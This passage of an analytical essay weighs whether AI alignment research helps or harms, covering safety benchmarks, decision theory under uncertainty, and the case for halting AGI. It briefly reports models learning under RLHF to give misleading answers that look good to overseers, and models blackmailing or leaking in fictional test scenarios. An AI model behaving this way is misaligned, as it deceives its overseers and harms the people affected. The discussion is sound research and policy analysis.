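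Critics also worry that RLHF hides problems. It rewards answers that look good to people, so a model can learn to give bad answers that look good. Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF, and that it helps them create realistic examples of models misleading their overseers. He accepted that there would be a strong case against the whole approach if it couldn't work, because most of its benefits wouldn't be real. He thought the main argument that safety-minded people had done harm was that they had helped train language models at all.

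### Do safety tests measure safety?

Ren and colleagues studied whether safety tests mostly measure general ability. They gave 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 standard tests of skills such as reasoning and mathematics. They weighted the tests so that the score captured as much of the variation between the models as possible, which was about 71%. They then compared the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety test.

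A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. Higher scores mean safer behaviour on every test, so a negative correlation means more capable models tend to behave less safely.

| What the test measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising everyday ethical norms (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
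| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Resisting prompts that people wrote to get around safeguards | −31.4% |
| Not simply agreeing with the user | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely tied to general capability. A company can raise its score on such a benchmark by training a larger model and then call the result progress on safety. This is good evidence that the benchmarks can give false assurance.

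The study is weaker evidence of capability spillover because it compared finished models, which doesn't show whether research aimed at a safety test makes models more capable. Such research can also have a large commercial effect even when the test has a low correlation with capability. For example, teaching a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests may not make it more capable, but it could make a company willing to release it.

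The same problem affects a proposal in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) that a safety fund pay only for projects whose measured correlation with capability is below a set limit. The limit could exclude some capability research labeled as safety work, but it wouldn't exclude a project that helped companies mainly by making their products easier to sell.

Later studies suggest that the relationship varies with the kind of safety and how researchers measure it. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10, on a scale from −1 to 1, between models' general quality and their reluctance to use dangerous capabilities. *LPS-Bench* (2026) tested AI agents on long computer tasks and found that more capable models were generally safer, which it attributed partly to safety training. Its safety figures excluded runs in which the agent failed to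 carry out the task.

Newer, more capable models aren't always safer, either. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how AI applies human rights to people's lives, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher on capability than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 points higher on capability than Gemini 3 Flash, but only 0.11 points higher on avoiding harm.

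*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily a safety score can mislead. In one benchmark, models judge whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" would score 0.69 out of 1 on the benchmark's main measure, higher than five of the 21 models tested. Models' scores correlated strongly with their general knowledge, but the share of harmless records they judged correctly did not.

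Results from small samples can also be misleading. Wang and colleagues found that models with more general knowledge were worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 among 21 models. The correlation weakened to −0.16 when they studied 40 models.

Greater capability therefore doesn't reliably bring safety, which supports work aimed specifically at safety. There is some evidence that such work helps. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, reports that training aimed at safe behaviour reduced agents' vulnerability much more than would be expected from a general increase in capability.

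### Should safety researchers stop?

The LessWrong post *The case for stopping AI safety research* argues that safety researchers are still solving easy problems and giving companies the solutions for free, which speeds up AI development. It also argues that fixing the failures people can see leaves behind failures they can't understand or predict.

One commenter replied that progress in AI comes mainly from using more computing power, and that current safety research doesn't make models larger or their algorithms more efficient. Another answered that making models more usable lets companies keep scaling them up. Both can be right, because research can help a company fund its next model without adding to the current model's abilities.

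A different commenter argued that because more than ten times as many people were working on capabilities as on safety, capabilities progress would speed up by less than 10% if every safety researcher switched to capabilities and was equally good at it. Their accidental contribution should be smaller still. Keeping safety research secret to prevent spillover might slow it by half, which would be a large loss for avoiding such a small effect.

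If AGI is ten years away, progress that is 10% faster brings it about 11 months closer. This upper estimate is useful, but it assumes each person has a similar effect. The dispute over ChatGPT is partly about whether a small group of safety researchers had an effect far out of proportion to their number. The estimate also doesn't cover false assurance, since one misleading test could affect a decision to launch AGI without speeding up research.

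Stopping alignment work would also do harm before anyone builds AGI. *Position* (2026), which warns that governments could use alignment methods for censorship, still opposes a halt to the research. It cites reports of suicides linked to poorly aligned chatbots and the danger that criminals will use models without safeguards. Preventing these harms is worthwhile even if the work doesn't help align an AGI.

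Leaving the field wouldn't stop companies from building AI either. If 10,000 safety researchers quit and companies continued as before, *b* would stay at 70% and *a* would fall by whatever the researchers were adding. But this argument applies only to research that companies wouldn't do themselves. If they would make their chatbots follow instructions anyway, a safety researcher who does it for them mostly saves them time.

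### Which work is most exposed?

The objections affect some kinds of work much more than others.

| Work | Main way it could do harm |
|---|---|
| Making models follow instructions | Makes AI easier to sell and easier to misuse |
| Testing and auditing models | Gives false assurance |
| Studying how models work inside | Helps companies build more capable models |
| Limiting what an untrusted AI can do | Encourages companies to use AI they would otherwise hold back |
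| Studying whether alignment is possible | Creates misplaced confidence if the result is wrong |
| Funding or joining a company that builds AGI | Directly helps to build it |

An AI that does exactly what its operator wants is also useful to an operator who wants to hurt people. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) treats the size of this risk as an empirical question and argues that it isn't enough reason to give up on alignment. It recommends looking for methods that prevent an AI takeover without giving operators such fine control over the AI. It also recommends that alignment papers include a short assessment of whether their methods could help malicious people.

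Cappelen and colleagues' argument applies to any work in the table that lets companies run more powerful AI before something goes wrong. It applies much less to research on whether alignment is possible, which needn't make any current system more reliable. Spillover is also less of a concern for research on problems that will appear only in more powerful systems, because solving them does little for today's products. But researchers can't easily test solutions to problems that no existing system has, so the work with the least spillover may also be the hardest to check.

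Tests and audits are different because much of the danger comes from how people use them. In the earlier example, the builders became far too willing to launch after their design passed. If the chance of a launch had stayed at 40% after a pass, the same test would have cut the chance of a misaligned launch from 38% to 19%.

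## What follows if nobody can estimate the chance?

Nobody has measured *a*, the chance that an AGI would be aligned, or *b*, the chance that somebody builds one. Critics of the small-chance argument object that the values used for *a* and *b* are invented, so the result of multiplying them by 8 billion lives is invented too.

Breaking *a* into three factors, as before, doesn't help much if the factors are guesses too. If each could reasonably be anything from 10% to 70%, *a* could be anything from 0.1% to 34%.

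### Low chances and unknown chances

The critics object that the chance of aligning an AGI is unknown, which is different from objecting that it's low. A lottery ticket has a low chance of winning, and anyone who knows the rules can work out how low. The chance of aligning an AGI may be low too, but if it's unknown, it could also turn out to be 60%.

*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) compares decision rules using Daniel Ellsberg's urn, an example in which many people treat known and unknown chances differently. The urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The chance of drawing red is one in three, while the chance of drawing black could be anything from zero to two in three. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single credence in black fits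 both choices, because the first implies a credence below one in three and the second a credence above it. These people seem to be avoiding unknown chances, and philosophers disagree about whether that is rational.

An imprecise credence represents this kind of ignorance with a range or set of probabilities. Someone facing the urn might have a credence in black of zero to two-thirds. Each probability in that range is admissible, meaning that the evidence doesn't rule it out. A range that starts at zero leaves open that the chance is much higher, so it differs from a credence of zero.

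### The survival model with ranges

Suppose that alignment research adds between 0 and 1 percentage point to *a*, and that through spillover and false assurance it adds between 0 and 2 points to *b*. Starting from *a* = 5% and *b* = 70%, the chance of survival, *S*, changes as follows:

| Added to *a* | Added to *b* | Change in *S* | Expected lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0 points | +0.7 points | +56 million |
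| 0 points | 0 points | 0 points | 0 |
| 1 point | 2 points | −1.2 points | −94 million |
| 0 points | 2 points | −1.9 points | −152 million |

The effect therefore lies somewhere between −1.9 and +0.7 points, and what to do about it depends on the decision rule.

One approach is to average the range into a single number. At the midpoint of each input's range, research adds half a point to *a* and one point to *b*, which lowers *S* by 0.6 points, or 48 million expected lives. But the average depends on how people spread their credence over the range. Someone might think the rise in *b* is equally likely to fall between 0.002 and 0.02 points, between 0.02 and 0.2, or between 0.2 and 2. Spreading credence evenly over orders of magnitude in this way gives an expected rise of only 0.29 points, and research then raises *S* by about 0.08 points, or 6 million expected lives. Both are natural ways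 to express ignorance about *b*, but they lead to opposite conclusions about whether research helps.

Other rules use every admissible probability. The liberal rule, as Mogensen calls it, permits any act that has the highest expected value on at least one admissible probability. The maximality rule permits any act unless some single alternative has a higher expected value on every admissible probability. If the only choice is between doing the research and not doing it, the two rules agree and permit both options.

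A third rule is to choose the option with the highest minimum expected value across the admissible probabilities. Research could lower *S* by 1.9 points, so this rule rejects it. The rule uses the least favorable admissible probabilities for each option, but it doesn't assume that the worst possible outcome will happen.

The rules differ more when there are three options. Suppose that only two estimates are admissible, one from each end of the range, and that someone could also persuade an equal number of existing researchers to stop:

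| Option | Change in *S* if research only helps | Change in *S* if research only harms |
|---|---|---|
| Add research | +0.7 points | −1.9 points |
| Persuade researchers to stop | −0.7 points | +1.9 points |
| Do neither | 0 points | 0 points |

Giving the two estimates equal weight favours persuading researchers to stop. The worst-case rule favours doing neither. The liberal rule permits the first two options but forbids doing neither, because that isn't best on either estimate. The maximality rule permits all three, because no option beats another on both estimates.

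### A benefit that might be zero

If research can't raise *b*, its effect lies between 0 and +0.7 points. No admissible estimate makes the research harmful, and averaging the range gives a gain of 0.35 points, or 28 million expected lives. A critic might say there is no reason to pay for work that could easily achieve nothing, but this objection is weak.

If the money for research would certainly save 1,000 people when spent another way, research is worse at the lowest admissible chance of success and far better at the highest. Averaging still favours research by a wide margin, and the maximality rule permits either choice. Only the worst-case rule rejects research. It would also reject an expensive search for a missing child if the lowest admissible chance of finding the child were zero, and most people would want a better reason to call off the search.

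When nobody knows whether alignment work helps or harms, people who average can get either answer from the same evidence, and the permissive rules allow both. The small-chance argument is meant to show that the work *should* continue, but under the maximality rule it would show only that the work *may* continue. It would be reasonable either to join the field or to refuse.

### Cluelessness

Hilary Greaves set out the general problem in her 2016 paper *Cluelessness*, which begins with a case that is less serious than it looks. Helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds. That changes which children they conceive and everything those children later do. These effects don't fade with time and are unlikely to cancel out. If an action has 10,000 independent effects of equal size, each equally likely to be good or bad, their total will typically be about 100 times the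 size of one effect.

Greaves doesn't think this should trouble anyone. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which *not* helping her does. The two possibilities deserve equal credence, so they cancel out when comparing expected values, and people can decide based on the effects they foresee.

She uses the term "complex cluelessness" for a different kind of case, in which there are specific reasons to think one option has better long-run effects, specific reasons to think the other does, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is giving away bed nets to prevent malaria. The nets save children, but that may change the size of the population, and there are serious arguments that a larger population would be good and serious arguments that it would be bad. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so there's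 no reason to assume they balance.

Alignment research seems to be a complex case too. One set of arguments concerns whether the methods will work on far more capable systems, and another concerns what investors and companies will do with the results. Even if both sets are reasonable, there is no obvious common scale for comparing them. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that even her simple cases are more troubling than she believes.

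Greaves tentatively represents this kind of cluelessness with imprecise credences. She thinks the maximality rule doesn't explain why such choices are uncomfortable. It permits both options, as it does when two options are known to be equally good, and choosing between those isn't uncomfortable. A stricter rule, which forbids an act if any admissible estimate favours another, would forbid both. She prefers to say that it is indeterminate which act is permissible, but she isn't sure that any of this explains the discomfort. People face similarly conflicting reasons when they choose a job or decide whether to have children, and most manage to decide.

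Mogensen (2021) applies this problem to charity by comparing the Against Malaria Foundation, which can save a young child's life for roughly $4,500, with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which spends about $7,500 to grant one wish to a seriously ill child. Most people who want to do the most good would choose the Against Malaria Foundation. But if the long-term future matters enormously, the comparison may depend on which donation makes human extinction slightly less likely, and nobody knows which one does. Some admissible estimate might favour Make-A-Wish, and the maximality rule would then permit either donation.

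Mogensen doubts that this favours work aimed directly at preventing extinction, because there is little evidence that such work achieves its ultimate aims and nobody can observe the results over the relevant timescales. He suspects that even perfectly impartial people wouldn't be obliged to choose it. He is still inclined to believe that the usual priorities are right, but he can't find a decision theory that supports them and also adequately accounts for the uncertainty.

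### Consequences that nobody has thought of

The ranges in the survival model cover effects that somebody has listed, but Anthony DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that people can't even conceive of many of the relevant futures. He calls this unawareness and thinks it makes the overall value of most strategies too imprecise to compare.

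The dispute over RLHF shows how an effect left off the list could matter. A researcher assessing the method in 2017 could have listed better-behaved models and more useful products, but would have found it much harder to foresee the race that followed ChatGPT.

An obvious response is that unknown benefits and harms cancel out. DiGiovanni (2026), in a summary also called *Cluelessness*, replies that not knowing the overall direction doesn't make the two sides equal. Discovering one new consequence should change what people expect of the undiscovered ones, so the two sides would no longer balance. He also doubts that vague goals such as keeping options open or doing more research escape the problem, since they too have unknown effects.

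His argument works only if the ranges are wide and every probability inside them counts. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* objects that there is no sharp line between admissible and inadmissible probabilities. Suppose research looks helpful on every estimate except a few at the extreme edge of the range. The maximality rule then permits stopping the work only if those few are admissible. It seems wrong for the decision to depend entirely on where someone draws a blurry boundary. But this objection hardly affects the example above, because research there is harmful over a large part of the range.

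### Should credences be sharp?

Elga (2010) argues in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* that perfectly rational people don't have imprecise credences. His argument uses two bets on the same claim, offered one after the other. Bet A loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it's false. Bet B wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it's false. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5.

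Suppose someone's credence in the claim runs from 10% to 80%. A's expected value then lies between −$5 and +$12.50, and B's between −$7.50 and +$10. The maximality rule permits the person to refuse A and later refuse B, and so to give up a guaranteed $5. Someone with a single credence can't make this mistake, because A is worth taking if the credence is below 60%, B is worth taking if it's above 40%, and every credence meets at least one of these conditions.

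Alignment funders could make the same mistake. If one project would help only if alignment is solvable and another would help only if it isn't, a funder might reject each as too uncertain, even though funding both would certainly do some good.

Bradley and Steele (2014) reply in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga assumes too much about how rational choices must fit together, and that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Sahlin and Weirich defend the worst-case rule in *Unsharp sharpness*. A person who looks ahead and follows that rule will accept A, knowing that they will then accept B to secure the $5.

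Some people keep a range of probabilities but act on its midpoint. In a correction to his paper, Elga notes that this rule is worse than he had thought, because it can lead people to bet in ways that no single set of probabilities would justify. For example, if three outcomes are mutually exclusive and each could have any probability from 0 to 100%, the midpoints are 50% each, which add up to 150%.

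Vasco Grilo (2026) uses Elga's paper to dismiss DiGiovanni's argument, which relies on imprecise probabilities. "I very much agree subjective probabilities should be sharp," he writes. This isn't enough to defend alignment research. Elga's bets may show that a rational person has to settle on some number, but they don't show which one. In the survival model, one person could settle on a loss of 0.6 points and another on a gain of 0.08. Both would have sharp credences, but they would disagree about whether the work helps.

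Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, suggests an intermediate position: people have a best guess, but further thought or evidence could easily change it. That would be a reason to investigate before spending heavily. *Should you go with your best guess?* replies that someone with a fragile guess still has a guess, while someone with an indeterminate belief has suspended judgement. The difference matters to a funder who must decide soon, because only a fragile guess gives them a number to use.

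### Why a high estimate may be wrong

Even people who are willing to assign a precise probability may distrust a particular expected-value calculation. In 2011, Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued against taking such estimates literally. He thought people should treat a rough calculation as weak evidence and combine it with what they already believe about the good that projects usually do.

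If both the prior belief and the error in the estimate follow a bell curve, and the prior is centred on zero, then:

adjusted value = estimate × *p*² / (*p*² + *e*²)

Here *p* is the spread of the prior and *e* is the typical error in the estimate. Suppose most projects change humanity's chance of survival by about 0.1 points or less in either direction, so *p* is 0.1. Someone estimates that a project would add 0.7 points, with a typical error of 0.7. The adjusted gain is 0.014 points, a fiftieth of the original estimate. An estimated gain of 7 points with a typical error of 7 shrinks even further, to 0.0014 points. Karnofsky used this kind of reasoning to explain why a mugger's enormous promise shouldn't persuade anyone.

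The adjusted gain still amounts to 1.1 million expected lives, and it depends heavily on the prior. If *p* is 1 point instead of 0.1, the adjusted gain is 0.47 points. A bell curve also treats very large effects as almost impossible, which may be wrong if a few projects in history mattered far more than the rest. People who can't agree on the prior will therefore get another range. Karnofsky's argument still gives them a good reason to prefer a project with a well-tested benefit over one with a similar benefit that is only a guess.

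Choosing the project with the highest estimate makes overestimation more likely, a problem James Smith and Robert Winkler named the optimizer's curse in 2006. Suppose a funder compares 100 projects that would each add 0.01 points to the chance of survival. The estimates are right on average but have a typical error of 0.02 points. The highest estimate will be about 0.06 points on average, six times the true value, because the funder is selecting the project with the largest upward error.

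In this example the funder loses nothing by choosing the winner over another project, since all 100 are equally good. But the funder does lose if it compares the winner's inflated estimate of 0.06 with a well-measured project worth 0.03 and wrongly picks the winner. Anyone who searches many speculative ideas for the one with the greatest expected value, as the small-chance argument encourages, should expect that idea to be worth less than estimated.

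### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Ignorance can also make people complacent. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, the blogger Scott Alexander answers the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press or fossil fuels, that nobody can foresee those of AI, and that existential risk is only one distant possibility among many. Cowen concluded that society should "take the plunge". Alexander calls this reasoning the "safe uncertainty fallacy" and objects that if people have no idea what will happen, they have no grounds for thinking it will be fine.

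He imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship 100 miles long on its way to Earth. People could list 100 things the aliens might want, only one of which is to kill everyone, but that wouldn't make the chance of extinction 1%. The items on the list aren't equally likely, and anyone could lower the figure by adding more harmless ones.

Past cases don't settle the matter either, because people can choose which cases to count. Humanity has survived about a hundred major inventions, which suggests a risk near zero. But Alexander counts about a dozen times when a more intelligent species arose from an earlier human ancestor, and says the newcomer wiped out its predecessor each time, which suggests a risk near 100%.

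Alexander puts the risk of extinction from AI at 33%, and says that someone with no information about a statement should give it a 50% chance of being true. But that default depends on how the possibilities are divided. Greaves discusses a book of unknown colour, which seems to have a 50% chance of being red if the options are "red" and "not red", but a much lower chance if they are red, blue, green and so on. Likewise, alignment has a 50% chance of success if the possibilities are success and failure, but 67% if they are success by 2035, success later, and failure.

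Alexander's main point holds despite this problem. Cowen's reasoning would make any poorly understood danger acceptable, and people would feel safer the less they knew.

### The precautionary principle

Ellen thinks that if nobody can estimate the chance, people should not build AGI. He argues that if nobody can guarantee its long-term safety, the precautionary principle is reason enough never to get close to building it. He adds that there are many more ways to break the complex systems people depend on than to improve them.

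The principle comes in weaker and stronger forms. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Under this weaker form, governments shouldn't wait for proof before acting, but they don't have to ban anything. Ellen needs a stronger form, in which anyone who wants to introduce a dangerous technology must first show that it is safe enough.

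The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that strong forms of the precautionary principle forbid everything, including precautions. For example, building AGI might kill everyone, but never building it might leave humanity without a defence against some other catastrophe. The principle also needs some limit on which dangers count, or people would have to obey anyone who could describe a disaster, as in Pascal's mugging. It can also lead people to ignore the benefits they give up.

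The philosopher Stephen Gardiner's narrower version avoids much of this. He would choose the option with the best worst case only when people lack reliable probabilities, care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option secures, and face alternatives that could have unacceptable results. He also requires the threats to be realistic. AGI clearly could have unacceptable results, and many people would say we lack reliable probabilities for it. The condition about gains is more contentious, because those who want AGI hope it will cure diseases and end poverty. The case for applying the principle is stronger for someone who would be satisfied with a world that goes on much as it does now.

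The principle counts much more heavily against building AGI than against studying how to align it. If a project would create an AGI that nobody else was going to build, every value of *a* below 100% makes survival less likely, so it doesn't matter that *a* is unknown. Even the maximality rule therefore forbids the project, unless benefits or other dangers that the model leaves out change the answer.

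The case is less clear for a company that joins an existing race. If its entry raises *b* from 70% to 75% and adds between 0 and 10 points to *a*, the change in *S* is between −4.8 and +2.8 points. The company can say that it might help, but a mistake could be permanent, and a precautionary rule would require it to show that it won't do harm.

Researchers can usually stop if they find that their work is doing harm, though they can't take back a method they have already published. They can also choose projects with little spillover. Suppose a project adds between 0.5 and 1 point to *a* and at most 0.2 points to *b*. It raises the chance of survival by between 0.16 and 0.7 points, so it helps under every admissible estimate. With the same cap on *b*, any project sure to add at least 0.27 points to *a* would do no harm. Researchers therefore need evidence that their work has some minimum benefit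 and a limit on how much it could help the people building AGI, but they don't need an exact estimate of the odds.

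## Would the same effort achieve more if spent on halting AGI?

People who recommend working tirelessly for a small chance of alignment often dismiss a halt because its chance of success is small. Critics call this a double standard. Katja Grace, who co-founded AI Impacts, made the complaint in 2022 in a half-joking account of how people worried about AI reason. In her account, they set out to design a godlike machine of perfect goodness, despite how ambitious that sounds, and after fifteen years they find it too hard. When somebody suggests stopping others from building the dangerous version, they reply that it would be delusional to try to coordinate so many people.

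Grace only tentatively favoured slowing AI down, but she was sure that people should judge a slowdown and alignment work by the same standard. She wrote that if they had treated alignment the way they treated a slowdown, Yudkowsky would have noticed the obstacles in 2005 and given up.

To answer this objection, defenders of alignment research have to show that it does more good than the same effort spent campaigning to halt AGI.

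### What a point costs

In the survival model, *S* = 1 − *b*(1 − *a*), where *b* is the chance that AGI is built and *a* is the chance that alignment succeeds. Lowering *b* by one percentage point adds 1 − *a* points to humanity's chance of survival, and raising *a* by one point adds *b* points. If *b* is 70% and *a* is 5%, the gains are 0.95 and 0.70 points, or 76 million and 56 million expected lives. Money is then better spent on campaigning for a halt, unless lowering *b* by a point costs more than 1.36 times as much as raising *a* by a point.

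| *b* | *a* | Gain from one point off *b* | Gain from one point on *a* | A halt is better if a point off *b* costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5% | 0.95 points | 0.70 points | 1.36 times a point on *a* |
| 70% | 50% | 0.50 points | 0.70 points | 0.71 times |
| 70% | 85% | 0.15 points | 0.70 points | 0.21 times |
| 99% | 5% | 0.95 points | 0.99 points | 0.96 times |

Optimists about alignment therefore have a good reason to prefer research, but pessimists have one only if they think *b* is much harder to change than *a*. Even for the person in the last row, who is almost certain that AGI is coming, raising the chance of a halt from 1% to 2% is worth nearly as much as adding a percentage point to *a*, although an attempt to halt AGI would still probably fail.

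Nobody has measured how much effort either alignment or a halt would take, and the answer may differ from person to person. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah said that one reason he didn't work on a slowdown was that he had limited resources and thought they would do more good in alignment, but he noted that this was specific to him. A diplomat or a trade unionist might reach the opposite conclusion. Grace similarly objected to people asking what "we" should do when they mean the few people already working on AI safety. If those people are badly placed to campaign for a halt, others may be able to do it better.

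### Why delay and research need each other

A temporary halt may not lower *b*, because somebody may build AGI as soon as the halt ends. It can still help by giving alignment researchers more time. Suppose their work adds one percentage point to *a* each year. A five-year halt would then raise *a* from 5% to 10% and the chance of survival from 33.5% to 37%, but only if the researchers kept working during it.

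Money can partly substitute for time. *What would we do if alignment were futile?*, a post from before ChatGPT that its author no longer endorses, guesses that the world was spending $100 million a year on alignment research and that progress grows with the square root of spending. If those guesses are right, spending 20 times as much would make progress about 4.5 times as fast, so researchers could do 22 years of work in five. Delay would also be more valuable to a well-funded field, since each extra year would yield as much progress as 4.5 years at the old budget.

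Poor prospects for alignment strengthen the case for a halt, but they also mean it has to last longer. Someone who thinks researchers only need more time can support a pause of a few decades. If Landry is right that no self-sufficient machinery can stay safe, a pause would only postpone the disaster, so the halt would have to be permanent.

### Has humanity held back before?

Ellen gave the researcher who thought AI progress couldn't stop a list of reasons why stopping it was "hard but doable". Ellen cited Matthijs Maas, who has studied technologies that institutions delayed or abandoned, including some that people had considered strategically valuable and nearly inevitable. Maas points out that technologies nobody deployed are hard to study, so people probably underestimate how often restraint happens.

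Grace argues that economic pressure is weaker than people think. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, while bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Penicillin is good evidence that valuable technologies don't develop automatically, but weaker evidence that AGI could be halted, because nobody was trying to stop penicillin and no company was spending billions to develop it.

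*What if we just didn't build AGI?* collects cases in which people did hold back deliberately.

| Technology | What people did | How far it went |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests in the atmosphere | Signed a treaty against them in 1963 | Testing moved underground and the arms race continued |
| Nuclear weapons in orbit | Banned them by treaty in 1967 | Governments kept their missiles on Earth |
| Recombinant DNA (combining genes from different organisms) | Scientists paused some experiments and agreed on safety guidelines in 1975 | The research went ahead under the guidelines |
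| Biological weapons | Banned them under a convention that took effect in 1975 | The Soviet Union ran a large secret programme |
| Human cloning | Banned it in many countries after the cloning of Dolly the sheep | The norm has held without a complete global treaty |

The essay acknowledges that these cases differ from AGI. Inspectors can count missile silos more easily than tell what a data centre is doing, and the same chips can train both harmless and dangerous systems. Most of the agreements date from 1963 to 1975, which may have been an unusually good time for reaching them. None required anyone to give up a product that investors valued at trillions of dollars.

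Even so, rival superpowers did agree to limit weapons that each of them wanted. The historical record suggests that a long delay is more achievable than a permanent ban, since people redirected or regulated several of these technologies instead of ending them. A delay is enough for someone who wants more time for research, but not for Landry.

### Would somebody else build it?

Doubts about a halt usually concern competition. In Das's *Experts doubtful if AI race can be slowed down* (2026), Pankit Desai, the head of a cybersecurity company, says that China may go ahead if the United States stops. The cryptographer Whitfield Diffie told Das that people who think they can control the speed of AI are "just deluding themselves". An expert cited in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) expects a slowdown to be even harder to negotiate than the nuclear treaties of the Cold War.

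Grace questions whether this is really an arms race. In her simplest game, two players each decide whether to build a weapon. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. Each player does better by building, whatever the other does. She then adds a chance, *d*, that any building at all destroys everything, which costs both players ten units. The expected payoffs are:

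| | If the rival builds | If the rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −1 − 10*d* | 9 − 20*d* |
| Hold back | −10 | 0 |

Each player does better by building if *d* is below 45%, and by holding back if *d* is above 90%, whatever the other does. Between those values, each does best by copying the other, so both will hold back if each trusts the other to do so.

Grace warns that her numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2023 that the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation might be 10–25%. At that level of risk, the game is an ordinary arms race, but it counts extinction as no worse than losing to a rival. If extinction is ten times worse, copying the other player is best whenever *d* is between about 8% and 90%, which includes Amodei's whole range. Someone who shares his view of the risk would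 then have good reason to accept a halt that the other side also observed, but not to halt alone.

A halt that leaves some builders out might still help. Suppose ten groups are trying to build AGI, and each has an independent 11.3% chance of doing so, which makes *b* 70%. Stopping five of them would cut *b* to 45%. But *b* might hardly fall if the remaining five hired the researchers and bought the chips that the stopped groups no longer needed. A treaty between the largest powers would help more if other countries couldn't easily get chips.

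Ellen argues that people would find it easier to hold back from building AGI than to align it. Aligning an AI is an example of what economists call a "principal-agent problem", the difficulty of getting someone to act on another person's behalf. Conflicts between people already create many such problems, and Ellen doubts that adding a more powerful and more alien agent will solve them. He adds that if a few people are likely to break an agreement not to build AGI, it is even less likely that everyone will work together to control self-learning machines.

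This comparison is a little unfair to alignment, because engineers can redesign a machine in ways that nobody can redesign a government. But Ellen is right that alignment doesn't avoid the need for cooperation. One of the three factors that make up *a* is the chance that builders use a solution if they have it, and a careful company's method won't protect anyone from a competitor that ignores it.

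### How positions moved from 2022 to 2026

In 2022 Yudkowsky expected little from politics. He thought the public would be "toothless" against the heads of AGI companies, and he had advised others not to tell people that those companies might cause human extinction. A commenter on *What would we do if alignment were futile?* doubted that governments would cooperate even if godlike aliens threatened anyone who built AGI with eternal suffering. Another commenter thought governments would act only after a sudden and visible disaster on the scale of the September 11 attacks.

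Yudkowsky changed his approach after the release of ChatGPT. In March 2023, an open letter asked AI companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He replied in TIME magazine that solving the alignment problem could easily take 30 years, and called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He wanted governments to track sales of the chips that train AI, limit the computing power anyone could use, and lower the limit as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement built a forbidden data centre, he wanted other countries to be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

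One reader thought the plan made sense for someone who was 99% sure of doom but was "absolutely insane" for someone who put the risk below 20%. The survival model partly supports this view. Suppose strict enforcement cut *b* from 70% to 40% but added a 10% risk of a nuclear war that would kill 5 billion people. The added war risk would cause 500 million expected deaths. If *a* is 5%, the lower *b* would save about 2.3 billion expected lives, so the plan is well worth the risk. If *a* is 85%, it would save only 360 million, so the plan does more harm than good.

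MIRI announced in January 2024 that it had made an international halt its main objective. It had become less hopeful that researchers would solve alignment in time, and more hopeful about politics, because the public and politicians had responded better than it expected. For example, the majority leader opened a US Senate forum by asking attendees for their probability of doom. MIRI still thought its policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than any other plan it knew of. If governments weren't ready for a ban, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the laws and equipment needed to impose a ban later.

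Some readers feared that the change would discourage technical researchers while achieving little in politics. One person at MIRI also disagreed with it, arguing that the institute was better suited to research, and that evidence aimed at regulators and company leaders would help more than appeals to the public.

Calls for a ban then reached a wider audience. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argued for one in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A public statement that October called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was both broad scientific agreement that people could build it safely and strong public support for building it.

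*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government for the means to slow AI development if that became necessary. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, called for slower progress so that safety measures could catch up. Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) quotes his view that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. Das reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported him.

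Geo News' *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026) lists the US government's reluctance among the main obstacles to a slowdown, along with competition and geopolitics. President Trump vowed that month never to "stifle" AI. His administration did set up a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and drew up an accord with AI companies that encouraged independent evaluators, but neither measure slows AI development. World leaders called for restraint at the United Nations. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed their calls on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous AI, but asked for practical measures.

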